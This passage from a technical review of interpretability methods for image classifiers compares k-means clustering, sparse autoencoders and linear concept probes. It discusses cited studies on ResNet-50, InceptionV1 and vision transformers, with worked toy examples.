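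The study excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the level expected from guessing, which probably raised all the averages a little. Grobrügge and colleagues credit HU-MCD's clearer concepts to SAM, which learned from outlines that people had drawn. SAM's outlines therefore suit people whether or not they suit the classifier. If a network groups wheels with the road beneath them, a cluster that accurately shows both may confuse people more than one that shows only the wheel. Grobrügge and colleagues test the method's faithfulness to the network separately, by removing regions and measuring the effect on the prediction.

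### How much class information the clusters retain

Boubekki and Clemmensen tested how well clusters can replace a classifier's final layer. They trained a ResNet-34 on each of three datasets and froze its weights. For each class, they then ran *k*-means on the position vectors of the training images. For CUB-200, a benchmark of 200 bird species, they used 10 clusters per species, or 2,000 centres in all. To classify a new image, the method assigns each position to its nearest centre, counts this as a vote for the centre's class, and picks the class with the most votes.

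They did this with vectors from the last block of layers and with vectors joined across the last three blocks. They also tried an existing method that clusters one average-pooled vector per image. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs for handwritten digits (MNIST), ten everyday categories (STL-10) and the birds.

| | MNIST | STL-10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
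| Clusters of pooled vectors | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Clusters of positions, last block | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Clusters of positions, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

With the last block, the votes came within four points of the original network even on the birds, although a vote records only which centre is nearest, not how close it is. The clusters therefore retain most of the information needed to tell the classes apart. The network itself may not divide the image this way, since the original classifier uses a weighted sum of all the channels and no clusters.

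Joining three blocks reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on the digits, 8.2 on the everyday categories and 26.3 on the birds, compared with the original network. Accuracy on the bird training images also fell, from 100% to 85.5%, so the clusters mixed up classes even on the images that produced them. Besides the scaling problem described earlier, a likely reason is that earlier layers represent colours and textures that many species share. Every species photographed against the sky can have a sky cluster with almost the same centre. A patch of sky then votes for the species whose centre is slightly closer, and its vote counts as much as that of a patch showing the bird's head.

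The loss matters for interpretation because analysts join layers to get finer maps. At the resolution of the second block, a map of a 224 × 224 image has 784 cells instead of 49, so it can follow the edge of a wing much more closely. However, the clusters behind that map classify the birds much less accurately. A fine boundary shows where the joined activations change, which may only reflect a change in colour that has little to do with the species.

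Boubekki and Clemmensen combine the two scales in their maps of class evidence. They measure the evidence at the last block, enlarge the map and average it within each finer segment. The outlines therefore come partly from earlier layers, but the evidence still comes from the last block's coarse grid. For a claim about why the network chose a species, it is safer to use clusters from the last block and treat the finer map as a guide to location.

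### The number of clusters, the starting point and vector length

The number of clusters varies between studies mostly by convention. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that ICE used 10, while ACE and CRAFT used 25. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to 10 clusters and an earlier layer than ACE uses, but users can change both.

No single number of clusters works best everywhere. Boubekki and colleagues measured how often one of NAVE's segments matched a labelled object in two photograph collections, VOC 2007 and COCO, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

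| Clusters | VOC 2007 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.2% | 45.4% |
| 5 | 52.1% | 57.3% |
| 7 | 44.1% | 60.0% |

The best number of clusters is three on VOC 2007 and seven on COCO, perhaps because COCO photographs contain more and smaller objects. When a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 processed a photograph of a person in front of a car, the person blended into the objects behind with five clusters, but their outline appeared with ten. A pattern that is missing with one number of clusters may therefore still be present in the layer.

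Statistical measures of cluster quality don't settle the question either. In *Clustering for Explainability* (2024), Lambert, Soni and colleagues grouped the channels of a ResNet-50 variant within single images. They used the silhouette score, which is high when vectors are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Going from three clusters to nine lowered the score when they compared the channels' whole activation maps, but raised it when they compared only the location of each channel's peak. The "best" number of clusters therefore depended on how they described the channels. It is sounder to run the analysis with several values of *k* and give more weight to clusters that persist across them.

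Even when the algorithm sets the number of clusters, the clusters depend on the data. Bäuerle and colleagues generally found more and finer clusters as they added images. In one dataset, they found a cluster of night scenes in the training set but not in the test set.

Repeating *k*-means with different random seeds shows whether the clusters depend on the starting point. The *adjusted Rand index* measures how well two runs agree. It counts the pairs of vectors that both runs put together or both keep apart, then corrects for chance. An index of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than random groupings of the same sizes. The two *k*-means results for the toy map agree on three of the six pairs. Random groupings of the same sizes would also agree on three on average, so the index is 0.

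Boubekki and colleagues noticed little variation between runs of NAVE. Hierarchical clustering always gives the same result for the same data, but it takes more computation, and its result can still change when the data change. Any clustering is therefore worth repeating on resampled images as well, keeping all positions from each image together.

The same index can measure how much vector length affects the clusters, by comparing the grouping of the original vectors with the grouping of the same vectors scaled to length one. If the two groupings disagree, some clusters probably differ mainly in response strength, and calling them separate patterns would be misleading.

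Clusters from an untrained network can also follow an object's outline, because its random filters still pass on colours and edges. With five clusters, NAVE's segments matched an object in VOC 2007 68.7% of the time for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and 45.2% of the time for the same architecture with random weights. With three clusters, the figures were much closer, at 62.0% and 52.6%. Clusters that follow an object's outline are therefore weak evidence that the network learned to recognise the object, unless they follow it clearly better than clusters from random weights.

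### Large backgrounds

Because *k*-means minimises the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster centres, large regions have more influence than small ones. Suppose a sample contains 450 vectors of pale sky, 450 of dark sky and 10 of beaks. The two skies are a distance of 1 apart, and the beaks are 4 away from the dark sky and further from the pale one. With two clusters, separating the beaks from all the sky gives a total of 900 × 0.5² = 225. Separating the skies and grouping the beaks with the dark one gives only about 157. The second split is therefore better by the *k*-means criterion, even though the beaks are four times as far from the dark sky as the pale sky is.

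Raising *k* to 3 solves this example, but real backgrounds have many shades and textures that can use up the extra clusters. Taking one position per image limits the influence of any single photograph, though sky will still be common if most photographs contain it. Another option is to drop regions that contribute little to the prediction. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis*, an extension of ACE called VRX masks such regions before it forms superpixels. This leaves more clusters for smaller patterns but, like sampling positions by their contribution, it depends on estimating those contributions accurately.

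With any approach, it helps to report how many images each cluster comes from and how much of their area it covers. A cluster of 5,000 vectors from 4,000 photographs is much better evidence of a recurring pattern than one of 5,000 vectors from 110 photographs, where most of the vectors may come from large lawns in a few images.

### Names and planted patterns

Analysts often name a cluster after looking at the few patches nearest its centre, which are its most typical members and can make it seem purer than it is. In Boubekki and colleagues' bird example, the cluster of heads, eyes and tails also contained watermarks. Someone who saw only the heads and eyes would call it "bird parts" and miss the possibility that the classifier uses watermarks as a shortcut.

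To test whether a cluster shows a recognisable concept, the analyst can draw patches at random from the whole cluster, including its edges, using images that weren't used to form it. People who don't know the class or the layer should then name the patches independently. In a small version of this test, Bäuerle and colleagues removed the labels from several clusters and asked eight machine-learning practitioners for short titles. Agreement was high. For example, most people described one cluster as flying or winged animals. But the group was small and the paper shows only selected clusters, so we can't tell from this how many of a layer's clusters people can name. It is also useful to compare the results with random clusters and clusters labelled by people, because a class such as "bird" will suggest plausible names even for a poor grouping.

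Agreement on a name also can't show which patterns the method missed. Finding those requires data with known patterns. The ECLAD paper uses synthetic images with planted patterns and compares each cluster's location with the pattern's true location. An analyst can do the same by training a network on images in which, say, a small red square determines the class, and checking whether any cluster isolates the squares. The network must classify the images well, or a missing cluster could mean that the network never learned the pattern. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because natural patterns such as fur vary far more than a red square and rarely have such clear edges.

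## Do sparse autoencoders describe regions better than clusters?

*k*-means clustering gives each region a single label, even if the region contains several patterns. A sparse autoencoder describes the region as a mixture of a few patterns from a dictionary that may hold thousands. This suits position vectors, which often combine an object with its background. But there is little evidence that sparse autoencoders work better than clustering for convolutional classifiers, and most of the recent tests used transformers.

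### Training on position vectors

The analyst collects position vectors from one layer and trains a small network to reproduce them. In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, an *encoder* turns a position vector **x** into a code **z**, and a *decoder* rebuilds the vector from the code:

**z** = ReLU(*E*(**x** − **b**)),

**x̂** = *D***z** + **c**.

Each column of *D* is a *dictionary entry*, a pattern of channel values, and **z** gives the amount of each entry in the vector. The constants **b** and **c** are learned along with *E* and *D*. Training minimises

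‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σₖ |*z*ₖ|.

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second penalizes every active entry, so most of the code stays at zero. A larger λ gives a sparser code and usually a larger error.

In the toy map, suppose that *E* and *D* leave vectors unchanged and that **b** and **c** are both (0.5, 0.5). The mixed position (2, 1) gets the code (1.5, 0.5), and the decoder rebuilds (2, 1) exactly. With λ = 0.1, its loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Across the grid, the first entry of the code is 3.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, and the second is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. These grids show where each entry fires, and the analyst can lay them over the photograph like a channel's heatmap.

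The penalty also shrinks the values that remain, so many autoencoders make the code sparse in other ways. *TopK* keeps the *k* largest values in each code and sets the rest to zero. *BatchTopK* applies the limit across a batch, so complicated positions can use more entries than plain ones. *JumpReLU* sets a value to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.

### One cluster or several entries

*K*-means has to group the mixed position with either the ball or the grass, while the code (1.5, 0.5) records both. Non-negative matrix factorisation can also record both, but the studies described earlier used only 10 or 25 patterns, whereas a sparse autoencoder's code usually has more entries than the layer has channels. The autoencoder's encoder also computes each code in one step instead of solving an optimisation problem for every vector.

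A sparse autoencoder can still learn entries that combine separate patterns. Suppose every entry has length one. Writing (2, 1) with a ball entry and a grass entry gives a sparsity penalty of 2 + 1 = 3, while using one entry that points along (2, 1) gives a penalty of √5 ≈ 2.24. If balls often lie on grass, the autoencoder can therefore reduce its loss by learning an entry for "ball on grass", and the region gets a single label again.

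### Missing curve detectors in InceptionV1

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) is an early example of applying sparse autoencoders to a convolutional image classifier. Researchers had already studied InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are channels that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on early layers and measured how their entries responded to artificial curves of various orientations and radii. Some entries closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to orientations that no channel covered, filling several gaps in the set.

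An analyst looking only at single channels could have concluded that the layer did not represent those orientations. But curves are a favourable case, because researchers knew what a complete set should look like. Finding these orientations also does not show that clustering would have missed them.

A later study of the same network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), reports examples of superposition across layers. It suggests automated interpretation as a next step towards understanding the whole network.

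### The comparison on ResNet-50

Kim and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with *bisecting k-means*, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two until there are as many clusters as required. They gave each method eight times as many concept vectors as the layer has channels, from 2,048 in stage 1 to 16,384 in stage 4. The table gives the relative error, which is the length of the difference between a vector and its rebuilt version, divided by the length of the original. It also gives the average number of concept vectors used per position, calculated from the published sparsity ratios.

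| Layer | Autoencoder error | *k*-means error | Entries used, autoencoder | Centres used, *k*-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `layer1.1` | 1.90 | 0.37 | 77 | 11 |
| `layer2.0` | 1.50 | 0.46 | 87 | 15 |
| `layer2.2` | 1.25 | 0.62 | 91 | 16 |
| `layer3.0` | 1.26 | 0.56 | 129 | 24 |
| `layer3.2` | 1.53 | 0.69 | 91 | 27 |
| `layer3.4` | 1.46 | 0.66 | 61 | 31 |
| `layer4.0` | 0.51 | 0.61 | 129 | 52 |
| `layer4.2` | 0.48 | 0.51 | 143 | 105 |

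For *k*-means, Kim and colleagues used the cluster centres as a dictionary and wrote each position vector as a weighted sum of several centres, rather than assigning each position to one cluster. They found the weights by *Lasso regression*, which minimises half the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. For the autoencoder, the encoder computed the weights.

This difference matters because predicting zero for every value gives a relative error of exactly 1. Lasso can always set every weight to zero, so its error never exceeds 1, whatever the dictionary. An encoder's error can exceed 1 because it makes one quick estimate of the code, which can overshoot or pick the wrong entries. The autoencoder's dictionary might therefore be much better than its error of 1.90 suggests.

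An autoencoder that always output zero would have an error of 1, so an error above 1 also needs an explanation. Training and scoring may have given different weight to short vectors. Suppose two vectors have lengths 10 and 1, and the autoencoder misses each by 3. The total squared error is 18 out of 101, or 18%, which would seem acceptable in training, but the relative errors are 0.3 and 3, which average 1.65. Kim and colleagues may also have left out a constant when scoring. Their general formula for rebuilding vectors has no constant term, but their autoencoder's decoder does, and omitting it could raise the error sharply. Poor training could also be the cause, but they report no training settings for these autoencoders.

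The autoencoder has a lower error than *k*-means in stage 4, but it also uses more entries there. At `layer4.0` it uses about 129 per position, compared with 52 centres for *k*-means, so its lower error may only reflect the longer description.

The amount of data could favour *k*-means. If Kim and colleagues learned the concepts from their sample of 50,000 position vectors per layer, each of the 16,384 centres in stage 4 represents about three vectors on average, and would be close enough to rebuild them well. They do not report testing on separate vectors. An autoencoder with the same number of concepts has about 67 million weights, which is a lot to learn from 50,000 examples. For the transformer experiments in the same paper, they trained each autoencoder on 500 million image patches.

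A fair rerun would use Lasso to find the weights for both dictionaries, and report the encoder's error separately to show how much error the shortcut adds. The entries should all have the same length, because Lasso penalises weights by their size, and a longer entry needs a smaller weight to produce the same vector. The comparison should plot error against the number of entries used, on images not used to fit either method, with several random seeds and enough training data. It should also put the rebuilt vectors back into ResNet-50 and measure its accuracy, because a small error in an important direction can reduce accuracy more than a large error elsewhere.

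Kim and colleagues chose *k*-means for tracing concepts between layers, partly because its centres come directly from observed vectors and an analyst can inspect the examples nearest to each one. In an illustration from the "grasshopper" class, which they present only as a sanity check, three *k*-means concepts were easier to label than three from the autoencoder. *K*-means centres with Lasso weights are the safer choice for someone who needs a dictionary for ResNet-50 now, but the comparison does not establish that clusters represent the layer better.

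### Reconstruction and interpretability

Low reconstruction error would not be enough to show that sparse autoencoders describe regions better than clusters, because it does not show that people can understand the entries. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on three vision transformers (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP) but not on convolutional networks.

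They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe each cell. A language model then received the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated an entry, and proposed an explanation of what the entry responds to. The model used that explanation and the captions of ten other images, five of them random, to predict the entry's activation in each cell. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation didn't help.

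Across 27 combinations of transformer, dataset and autoencoder, the autoencoders explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activations, but their average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The standard measures of autoencoder quality mostly did not correlate with one another or with the interpretability scores.

Many of these autoencoders were not very sparse. About half the entries were active in those trained with the simple penalty, and about 20% in the TopK ones. The third type, *matching pursuit*, had under 1% active and scored between 0.28 and 0.43, including the highest scores in the study. Low scores can also come from vague captions or a weak language model. In a survey of 16 people, their scores for 14 images correlated with the model's at 0.62, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.13 to 0.87) and the survey covered only two entries. The study is good evidence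 that an autoencoder can reconstruct well without having readable entries, but it scored only autoencoders, so it does not show that clusters would be more readable.

### Objects split into pieces

Both *k*-means and an ordinary sparse autoencoder treat each position separately, so shuffling the positions in every feature map would not change the total loss of either method. Both describe two neighbouring patches of a lawn alike only to the extent that the patches' vectors are similar.

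According to Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, this makes autoencoders likely to break objects into pieces. For example, one entry covers part of a staircase and other entries cover the rest, so each map has holes. The study used DINOv2, a transformer, in which neighbouring patches were clearly related. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of patches drawn at random from the same image.

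Their remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each position's code into two parts. The *smooth* part describes what the position shares with its surroundings, and the encoder estimates it from the neighbours without looking at the position itself. The *innovation* part describes what is left, such as an edge or a small object. Training adds a penalty proportional to

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ ‖**s**ᵢ − **s**ⱼ‖²,

where **s**ᵢ and **s**ⱼ are the smooth codes of neighbouring positions and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. If two patches of grass use different entries, each with a value of 1, the squared difference is 2. If they use the same entry, it is 0. A separate term encourages the innovation codes of neighbours to differ.

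Mencattini and colleagues tested the method on photographs with labelled regions. For each class, they found the entry that detected it best and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained on the labels. With TopK and 16 active entries per position, the best entries reached 57.5% of the probe's score in the ordinary autoencoder and 65.4% in Spatial-SAE. Scores also improved under the other three sparsity rules. However, the share of variance explained fell from 70.4% to 52.4%. Most of the loss was in fine spatial detail, which matters for finding small parts such as a beak.

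The ordinary autoencoder showed a similar trade-off as its limit on active entries rose from 8 to 256. The variance explained increased from 61.1% to 91.2%, but the score of its best entries fell from 58.0% to 48.0%. Ranking dictionaries by reconstruction error, as was done on ResNet-50, can therefore put first the one whose entries match labelled concepts less well.

The gains deserve some caution because a method trained to produce continuous maps has an advantage when the labels are continuous regions. Spatial-SAE also won most comparisons on synthetic data with known concepts, but there it received the smooth and innovation parts separately, while the ordinary autoencoder received only their sum. In a fairer comparison, both models received the separate parts and only one had the spatial penalty. The penalty improved concept detection in 91% of settings at its weakest strength and 79%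 at its strongest, so it helps but needs tuning.

The argument about shuffling also applies to an autoencoder trained on ResNet-50's position vectors, but these results do not show that the remedy would work there. The method links each position to those within two steps. On DINOv2's 16 × 16 grid, that links a position away from the edge to 12 of the other 255. On ResNet-50's 7 × 7 grid, it would link a central position to 12 of the other 48, and smoothing over about a quarter of the image could erase a small object. Stages 2 and 3 have finer grids, so either would be a better place to try the method.

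Even a map without holes may not show where the evidence is. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained autoencoders on CLIP ViT-L/14, another transformer. One entry, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but attribution traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 entries in each layer by hand, and about 14% of those in layer 22 had this kind of mismatch. Convolutional networks do not mix distant patches in the same way, so the 14% figure does not apply to them. For late layers, though, an entry's map is still worth checking against an instance-specific field.

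### Random baselines

An interpretability score is hard to judge without knowing what a meaningless dictionary would score. Large random dictionaries can reconstruct vectors surprisingly well because they offer many directions to choose from. In stage 4, where vectors have 2,048 channels, Kim and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 directions. By a rough calculation, if those directions were random, choosing the 143 that best match any given vector and fitting their weights by least squares would give a relative error of about 0.8. The autoencoder's error at `layer4.2`, with the same number of entries, is clearly better at 0.48. From `layer1.1` to `layer3.4`, its errors are worse than those of any random dictionary with Lasso weights, which cannot exceed 1. These errors suggest a fault in the encoder, its training or the scoring, and are weak evidence about whether sparse dictionaries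 suit early layers.

Random controls for interpretability are just as important. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the image patches, and the average score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to −0.01. This shows that the language model's predictions depended on the patches' content, but not that the autoencoder learned anything useful. A random direction also responds more to some patches than others, and a language model might describe those patches reasonably well. Earlier work on convolutional networks found that the top images for random mixtures of channels can look consistent.

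To rule this out, the analyst needs to run the whole scoring procedure on a dictionary of random directions with the same number of active entries. As with clusters, an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained network is a useful second control. If the trained dictionary scores no better than these controls, its readable entries are not evidence that the classifier learned those concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 and 2026, including one by Korznikov and colleagues, that found autoencoder concepts unstable or fragile, which makes such controls more important.

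### Separate directions for detecting and writing a concept

A cluster centre is a single vector, and analysts use it both to detect a pattern and to represent it. A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each entry: a row of the encoder, which reads the pattern from the activations, and a column of the decoder, which writes it back. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain why one vector is not enough. They call the vector that detects a concept its *decoding direction* and the vector the network adds when the concept is present its *encoding direction*. (The names are the reverse of the autoencoder's, where the encoder does the reading.)

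Suppose each unit of "ball" adds (1, 0.5) to the toy layer's activations, because balls also weakly activate the grass channel, and each unit of grass adds (0, 1). A vector of (2, 2) then contains two units of ball and one of grass. To measure the ball without interference from the grass, the detector must use only the first channel, so its decoding direction is (1, 0), which gives 2.

Suppose the analyst wants to remove the ball and see how the prediction changes. Subtracting two units of the encoding direction leaves (0, 1), which is the grass alone. Subtracting two units of the decoding direction leaves (0, 2), which is twice the actual amount of grass. The analyst therefore needs the decoding direction to find a concept and the encoding direction to change it.

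Given a detector's score *z* at many positions, Doumanoglou and colleagues estimate the encoding direction as

**ŝ** = cov(**x**, *z*) / var(*z*).

A concept's encoding direction gives the average change in each channel's activation when the concept detector's score rises by one. The method learns the detectors by grouping vectors with similar directions, without reconstructing the activations. It also uses the network's later layers to guide the search, by matching positions where the detectors are uncertain with cases where the network's prediction is uncertain. To check that a concept influences the classifier, the method moves activations along the concept's encoding direction and compares the effect with that of random directions. It recovered the true pairs of detectors and encoding directions in synthetic data, and on real networks it often scored substantially better on interpretability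 than principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization.

In an earlier version with one vector per concept, *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) rotated the channels of a ResNet-50 to find directions that match concepts and influence predictions. One of its measures adds up how well the best detector for each concept overlaps the labelled areas. This total rose from 16.2 for the original channels to 18.5 for a rotation learned from the activations alone, and to 26.9 when the search also used the classifier's predictions. A random rotation makes channels harder to interpret, so the benefit comes from choosing the directions well.

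The formula for the encoding direction assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the image. If every extra unit of ball tends to come with half a unit of grass, the estimate becomes (1, 0.5) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), and removing the "ball" also removes some of the grass. Adding photographs of balls indoors or of grass without balls would reduce this error.

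## How do probes test for a named concept?

Clustering and sparse autoencoders find patterns that the analyst must then name. To test for a concept chosen in advance, such as "horse", the analyst labels examples of it and trains a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the labels from a layer's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. The weights form a vector in activation space, called a *concept direction* or *concept activation vector* (CAV).

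If the probe predicts well on new images, the layer contains information about the concept or about something that usually accompanies it. Analysts need further evidence to conclude that the probe's direction represents the concept or that the classifier uses the concept to make its predictions, though they often draw these conclusions from the probe's accuracy.

### Labels for whole images

The easiest label to collect records only whether the concept appears somewhere in the picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such labels in a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). The analyst collects pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary between the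 two groups. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's own classes, and a small collection can be enough. To study the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures of each concept, including "arms", from an image search engine.

TCAV flattens the feature map, so its probe has a separate weight for every channel at every position. If *z*ₖᵢ is the value of channel *k* at position *i*, the *flattened probe* computes

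score = *b* + Σₖ Σᵢ *v*ₖᵢ*z*ₖᵢ

and predicts that the concept is present if the score is positive. The *pooled probe* first averages each channel over the grid to get *z̄*ₖ, and then computes

score = *b* + Σₖ *a*ₖ*z̄*ₖ.

A probe on the flattened 7 × 7 × 2048 map from ResNet-50 has 100,352 weights, and one on the pooled map has 2,048. Analysts often fit either probe to about 100 images.

The pooled probe is a flattened probe whose weights are the same at every position. If *v*ₖᵢ = *a*ₖ for every *i*, the weight moves outside the sum over positions:

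Σₖ Σᵢ *a*ₖ*z*ₖᵢ = Σₖ *a*ₖ (Σᵢ *z*ₖᵢ).

The bracket contains the channel's total over the grid, which is its average times the number of positions. Multiplying by that number only rescales the weights, so summing and averaging give the same direction. The toy map's four position scores for "ball" (8, 3, −1 and −2) showed this equivalence earlier.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue for equal weights because a flattened probe has to learn separately that a wheel at the bottom left and a wheel at the bottom right both suggest a car. Its extra weights also make it more likely to fit coincidences.

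Even a linear probe with 2,048 weights has far more weights than 100 images can determine. If the 100 activation vectors are linearly independent, some set of weights will produce any 100 scores, so the probe can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the layer contains the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their probes separated the training images perfectly for all 148 concepts they tested.

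Many different directions can fit the same data, and the training procedure determines which one the analyst gets. In logistic regression with no penalty on the weights, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so only the direction of the weight vector is worth interpreting, not its length. The direction also depends on the optimiser. With the same data and loss, stochastic gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest margin, while Adam, another common optimiser, produced a clearly different distribution of weights.

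### Outlines of the concept

A more detailed label is a mask that marks which pixels show the concept. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses masks to test single channels. Its images come from Broden, a collection that Fong and Vedaldi describe as having over 60,000 images and 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes. For each channel and concept, the method takes these steps:

1. Record the channel's activations on every image and find the threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
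2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. Divide the area shared by the marked pixels and the concept's masks by their combined area, across the whole dataset. This ratio is the *intersection over union* (IoU).
4. Call the channel a detector for the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, the cutoff given in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022).

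If a channel marks 1,000 pixels and a concept covers 1,000, they need to share only 77 pixels to reach an IoU of 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low and unexplained. Even so, only a small fraction of the channels in a ResNet passed it, and only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching channel.

Scores are low partly because the scoring rule compares a channel's peaks with whole objects. A channel that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every marked pixel is correct. *Network Dissection* reports that its qualitative results don't depend on the threshold, although the number of detectors does. The scores are thus more useful for comparing layers or networks than for calling a particular channel a "dog detector". The scores also depend on the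 vocabulary, because a channel that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly even if its pattern is clear.

Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec uses the same thresholds but combines the channels. At each position, it adds up the weights of the channels that exceed their thresholds, and it trains those weights so that the result matches the mask. A second version is a pooled probe trained on image labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 76% of concepts when outlining the concept and for 88% when predicting whether it was present. Of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse at predicting presence, 103 had at most 20 positive training images.

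The two versions also produced different directions for the same concept in the same layer. The table lists the concepts whose directions were nearest, with cosine similarities in brackets.

| Concept | Trained on outlines | Trained on image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat (0.81), horse (0.73) | muzzle (0.73), paw (0.65) |
| House | building (0.77), henhouse (0.62) | path (0.56), dacha (0.54) |
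| Wheel | bicycle (0.86), motorbike (0.66) | headlight (0.66), car (0.53) |

Most of a concept's neighbours are similar objects when the probe is trained with outlines, but with image labels many are things that appear in the same picture, such as a path for a house or a headlight for a wheel. A probe trained with image labels can score well by using anything that tends to accompany the concept, while one trained with outlines is penalised for responding to a path outside the house.

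Outlines reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because a position vector from a late layer can still contain information about the surrounding pasture even when its position is inside a horse's outline.

Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted directions. The concept nearest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", but the cosine similarity was only 0.17. With 256 channels and 682 outlined concepts, the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.2. So the only evidence is that the nearest concept makes sense, and a few chosen examples can't show how often it does.

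### A separate direction for each image

Using a single direction for "car" means assuming that the layer represents all cars in roughly the same way. If near cars had the direction (1, 0) and distant cars (0, 1), an average direction of (0.5, 0.5) would be 45 degrees from both and hide the difference. Mikriukov and colleagues report that training on as few as 50 to 100 images can average out smaller variants in this way.

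Mikriukov and colleagues compute local concept embeddings by fitting the channel weights to one image and its mask. This produces one vector per image, and an analyst can then cluster the vectors. In several networks, they found separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. They chose by hand where to cut the cluster hierarchy, so the number of groups was partly their decision. The average vector of each group can serve as a probe for that variant of the concept.

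Clustering the vectors of several concepts together can show which concepts a layer confuses. In one layer of DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, one cluster mixed bicycles with motorcycles and another mixed capybaras with bears. The training data contained no capybaras, so the second mixture is unsurprising. Some apparent confusion comes from the labels, as when annotators mark the same vehicle as both a car and a truck.

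Each vector also depends on the background. A cat on a sofa may need different weights if there is a dog beside it, because fluffiness no longer distinguishes the cat. The clusters can therefore reflect backgrounds as well as kinds of cat or car. This is useful for finding images with a similar object in a similar setting. But before claiming that a cluster is a variant of the object, an analyst should check that its members have varied backgrounds.

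Some vectors come from failed fits. In one layer of the object detector YOLOv5, 73% of the fits had no overlap with the mask when the weights started at one, compared with 22% when they started at zero. In the classifier MobileNetV3, starting at zero gave a failure rate of at most 1.2% in every layer tested. It is best to discard vectors that don't reproduce their own mask before looking for clusters or outliers.

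### Labels chosen by the network's own gradients

Drawing masks is slow. HINT, which Wang and colleagues developed, uses the network to choose the positions instead. It starts with images that contain the concept and calculates how sensitive the network's output for that concept is to each position in the feature map. It scales these sensitivities to lie between 0 and 1, then treats positions at 0.5 or above as examples of the concept and the rest as background. A linear classifier learns to separate the concept's position vectors from those of other concepts and the background:

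confidence = σ(**a** · **r**).

Here **r** is one position vector, **a** contains one weight per channel, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

HINT takes its concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, so it can test for "mammal" or "animal" as well as for ImageNet's specific classes. It measures each channel's importance by retraining the classifier on random subsets of channels, with and without that channel. In VGG-19, channel 445 was important for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal", "carnivore" and "canine". Channel 199 was important for both "mammal" and "bird". Wang and colleagues use this kind of sharing to explain why the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

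HINT's drawback is that its labels depend on what the network is sensitive to. If a classifier recognises boats partly by the water, positions that show water can become training examples of "boat". The probe would then summarise the network's evidence for boats reasonably well, but it would be a poor test of whether the layer distinguishes a boat from water, which requires labels from outside the network.

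### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a probe's accuracy indicates what it has learned. They took activations from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, after the first block of its last stage. From Broden they selected the 148 object concepts that appeared in at least 150 images and covered at least 1% of the image area. Each probe was a logistic regression on the flattened activations, trained on 50 positive and 50 negative images. The test set had 100 of each, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

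For each concept, they then trained a second probe without any examples of that concept. For "horse", they ran the ordinary probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They trained the second probe to separate these false positives from the original negative images, and tested it on images that did contain horses.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained without the concept averaged 74%. An analyst who saw only the 74% might well conclude that the probe had found the concept. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room.

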